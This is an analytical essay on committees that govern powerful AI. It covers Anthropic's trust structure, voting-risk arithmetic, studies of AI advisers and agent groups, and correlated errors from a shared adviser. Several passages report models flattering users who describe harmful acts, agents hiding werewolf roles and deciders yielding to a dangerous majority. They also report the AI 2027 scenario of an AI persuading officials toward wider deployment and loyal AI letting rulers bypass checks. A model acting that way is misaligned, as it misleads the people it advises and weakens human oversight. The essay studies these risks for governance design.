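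The trust's power has limits. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), explains that one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes the person in it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of employees. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management. They therefore act more like voters than a ruling committee, choosing most of the directors, who supervise the executives who direct the AI.

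A vacant seat can affect who controls a board's decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a blog post by loops (2026), examines the company's charter as it stood before the share sale. The trust was entitled to a majority, four of the seven board seats, but had filled only three. If its three directors had disagreed with the three chosen by shareholders, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie.

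### Why a committee might be safer, and why it might not

The main argument for a committee is that anyone who wants to misuse a powerful AI system must first win over colleagues. Suppose each possible leader has a 10% chance of being willing to use it to seize power. With one leader, the risk is 10%. If five independently chosen members decide by majority, at least three must be willing, and the risk falls to 0.9%. Much of this reduction depends on how the members are chosen. If half the time all five follow the person who appointed them, and that person also has a 10% chance of being willing, the risk is about 5.4%.

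Weeks found that autocrats whom nobody could punish started the most conflicts, which gives this argument some support. People who seek sole power may also be more dangerous than the average committee member, in which case the committee would compare better with a sole ruler than the example suggests.

The most serious objection is that a committee's vote restrains a member only if other people enforce it. Until now, anyone who defied a committee has needed soldiers, officials or employees to cooperate. The French Convention could bring down Robespierre because armed men in Paris still had to choose whom to obey. *AI 2027* argues that rulers with fully loyal AI systems could ignore the law, the public and even their former allies. A member who controlled whose orders the AI obeyed could then do without the rest of the committee. The committee might keep meeting, and outsiders might keep trusting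 it, after it had lost its power.

This is a prediction about technology rather than a finding about groups, but it follows from the role that enforcement has played in past cases. If it is right, a committee's safety depends much less on its size than on whether the system will refuse an instruction that lacks the required votes, and whether any single member or engineer can change that.

Dividing power among five people protects them from one another more than it protects everyone else, because a committee that stays united could still do great harm. In one of the dictator games that Charness and Sutter list, groups gave away less than individuals did. The Committee of Public Safety presided over the Terror without a single dictator in charge.

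### People who take advice from AI

AI may also join a committee's discussions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether AI could help a junior member disagree with senior colleagues. They put 96 people into 24 groups of four and randomly made one member of each group the junior and the other three seniors. The groups discussed problems such as whom to promote to team leader. In one condition, a language model read the discussion and raised an objection to the majority's view about every eight messages. In another, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors could not tell which objections came from a person.

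The researchers expected the private channel to make juniors feel safer. Juniors participated more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied. When the AI presents a junior's idea, the junior may lose the credit for it and still have to watch colleagues dismiss it. The AI's own objections made the atmosphere more flexible and the members more satisfied. The experiment measured how members felt and participated, so it does not show whether either system led to better decisions.

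There is some reason to doubt that an AI devil's advocate would help. In experiments by Nemeth and colleagues, people thought less carefully about objections from a devil's advocate than about objections from someone who meant them, and the committee would know that the AI had been told to object. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) argues that language models' arguments can feel artificial because the models have no real stake in the outcome, while their air of authority can lead people to rely on them too much.

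De Jong and colleagues suggest using AI before a meeting instead, though they have not tested this. Members would first form their own views, then ask a language model to help express them, and finally use it to rehearse the objections colleagues might raise. The second step deliberately includes mild flattery to make members more willing to defend their positions. The process could help if members start out disagreeing, because each would bring a well-prepared case. If they already agree, it would give them all better arguments for the same side, which is how groups polarize.

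Stronger flattery is harmful. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 leading language models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or hurting someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those replies higher and trusted the model more. Companies that train models on users' ratings therefore have to guard against teaching them to flatter.

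The participants were individuals discussing their private lives, so applying this to rulers is an inference, but the reasoning is simple. Suppose half of a leader's plans are good, and an honest adviser approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A plan this adviser approves has a 90% chance of being good. If a flattering adviser approves 90% of the good plans and 60% of the bad ones, a plan it approves has only a 60% chance of being good. A leader who cannot tell the two advisers apart will be far too confident. Human courtiers have always had this effect, but an AI adviser could have it on every member of a committee at once.

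### Groups of AI agents

A committee may also have to supervise teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help. The agents may discuss their work with one another before anything reaches the committee. Experiments on such teams show how reliable their advice might be, but they are not evidence about how human committee members behave.

Agreement among AI agents is a poor sign that they are right. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, re-ran the discussions of 100 human groups with AI agents in place of the people. The groups had worked on a puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. For example, the cards might show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule might be that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only A and 7 could break the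 rule, but many people choose A and 4. Each agent started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion.

About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message, but nearly all the agents posted at least one. The fairest comparison is therefore with the 45 human groups in which everyone posted, 51.1% of which reached full agreement. The agents were versions of one DeepSeek model, and 85.2% of their groups agreed in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that the agents could not just recognise the puzzle. In reasoning mode, 98.7% of groups still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

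Shao also ran the original puzzle with the agents' messages hidden from one another. Full agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of the agreement came from agents following each other. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%. Those agents reached the same answer separately, perhaps because the model already knew this puzzle. Five copies of one model therefore do not provide five independent opinions in either mode.

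Debate can also make a group of agents less safe than one agent working alone. In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 questions for which some of the available evidence contained dangerous advice. The agents acted as an advisory group, arguing with each other before another copy of the model read the debate and decided alone. For each question, the researchers kept the evidence the same and changed only who argued for what, and how. The table shows how often the decider adopted the dangerous advice when all the agents used a DeepSeek chat model.

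| Debate | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with equal status | 0% | 0% |
| One agent argues for the dangerous option | 1% | 0% |
| That agent also has a senior title | 14% | 86% |
| Agents favouring it sound certain | 33% | 100% |
| A majority argues for it | 68% | 100% |

When one model judged the evidence on its own, it never chose the dangerous option. With five agents and a majority arguing for that option, that model and two others chose it every time, and a fourth chose it 77% of the time. All four were well behind the best models of late 2026, which may resist a majority better. Because the researchers told the agents what to argue, the experiment shows how easily a decider gives in to a bad majority, but not how often such a majority would form.

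The remedy that Mao and colleagues tested resembles the sealed written judgments that help human groups. The decider first recorded its own view of the evidence. It then read the debate without names, titles or claims of certainty, and could change its mind only if the debate revealed new evidence. With this remedy, it adopted the dangerous option 2% of the time when the majority favored that option. Recording a view first accounted for most of the improvement. Telling the decider to resist social pressure was no substitute, since 81% of its answers were then in an unusable form when the majority favored the dangerous option.

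Some agents in a team might also have hidden aims. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play Werewolf, a party game in which a few secret werewolves try to avoid discovery while the group discusses whom to eliminate. The werewolves won nine of 20 games in two line-ups that gave their roles to models with an accommodating style, and two of 20 in two line-ups that gave them to more assertive models. These are small numbers from a game, but they suggest that a committee should not take an agreeable manner as a sign that an agent is safe.

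### Who chooses the members and who can remove them

Like-minded members of a group push one another further in the direction they already lean. Of the findings about human groups, this is the one most likely to hold for committees that direct powerful AI. It appears in hundreds of experiments and in the votes of American appeals judges. It should therefore apply to a committee whose members all want to build AI quickly, or all want to stop it, since there is no obvious reason for groups to behave differently when the subject is AI.

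A committee that chooses its own members is more likely to be made up of people who think alike. At Anthropic, the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). But people with different careers can hold the same views about AI, and trustees who choose their own successors can pass over anyone who disagrees with them.

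Kahn also reported that a fifth trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. Still, if trustees can move into senior posts at the company, they have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, much as members of the Federal Reserve's committee do with their chair.

The evidence that leaders behave better when they can be removed is moderately strong, but it comes mainly from Weeks's comparison of autocracies, where other differences between regimes could explain part of the result. The trust can remove most of Anthropic's directors, but it is less clear who could remove the trustees. In early October, *loops* presumed that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust, but Anthropic had not published the agreement that would settle this at the time.

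Even a well-designed right of removal may weaken as AI improves. OpenAI's employees could reverse their board's decision in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. If AI systems do most of the research, a threat to resign will matter less. *AI 2027* adds that the public may be months behind in knowing what the best systems can do, and voters or legislators cannot object to a decision they have not heard about. Both points are inferences. If they are right, outsiders would need legal rights to information and removal before they lost their practical leverage.

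### One adviser for everyone

The members of past committees usually had different sources of information, such as their own ministries, newspapers and friends. If they all consult the same AI system, their errors will become more alike. The formula for the variance of an average shows what this costs. With five members, a correlation of r between any two members' errors, and a typical individual error of s, the committee's typical error is

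s√[r + (1 − r)/5].

Suppose that without AI each of a committee's five members has a typical error of 10, and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.3. If the committee averages their judgments, its typical error is about 6.6. If all five then use the same good AI adviser, which reduces each member's error to 7 but raises r to 0.9, the committee's error is about 6.7. The committee is no more accurate than before, even though each member's error has fallen by 30%.

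A sole ruler with the same adviser would also have an error of 7. The AI would cut the committee's accuracy advantage over one person from about a third to about 4%. The members would also find it hard to notice the problem, because the typical gap between two members' judgments would shrink from about 12 to about 3. They would probably take this agreement as a sign that they were right.

The correlation of 0.9 is an assumption, since nobody has measured how much a shared AI adviser correlates the errors of a real governing group. A much better adviser would still be worth having. If it reduced each member's error to 3, the committee's error would fall to about 2.9. But the committee would depend almost entirely on the adviser, and if the adviser was wrong or deceptive, five members would offer little more protection than one. In the disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, the AI uses the race with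 China to persuade officials to deploy it ever more widely.

Members could keep their errors more independent by writing down their own judgments before consulting any AI, as de Jong and colleagues propose, or by using systems from different companies. Using different systems may help less than it seems to, because different models may share some mistakes. In Shao's experiment, groups built from a Qwen model also agreed more than people did, and 42% of those groups agreed on a wrong answer.

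### Rivals, speed and mistakes that last

The experiments on competing groups suggest that a committee would not restrain a race with another laboratory or country, though they are only weak evidence that it would race harder than a sole ruler. A committee with no rival would avoid this pressure, which is the best argument for a single multilateral project. But such a project would also leave nobody outside it able to resist the committee.

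The evidence about speed applies least well to committees that direct AI. Blinder and Morgan did not time their student groups' discussions, and the presidents whom Schafer and Crichlow studied usually had at least hours to decide. A large team of AI agents might do months of work between a committee's weekly meetings. The committee might then be like the Israeli cabinet in June 1982, which met to consider Sharon's advance when it was nearly complete. It would probably have to decide beforehand what the agents may do without asking, and rely on automatic limits to stop them from doing more.

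Groups also do best at tasks they can repeat, because they learn faster from feedback than individuals do. A committee that releases a dangerous system may get no second attempt, so it would lose this advantage when the stakes are highest. Stricter voting rules can partly compensate. In the earlier example based on Sah and Stiglitz's model, where each member mistakenly approves 30% of bad projects, requiring four approvals out of five lets through only 3% of them. It also blocks nearly half of the good ones, which may be acceptable for steps that nobody can undo.

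The same rule should apply to continuing a project as to starting one, since a high threshold for stopping would protect a dangerous project once it was under way. If a system may keep running only while four of the five members approve, any two can halt it. But the 3% figure assumes that members judge independently. If all five ask the same AI whether a project is safe and accept its answer, and the AI mistakes 30% of bad projects for safe ones, those projects will pass however many approvals the rule requires.
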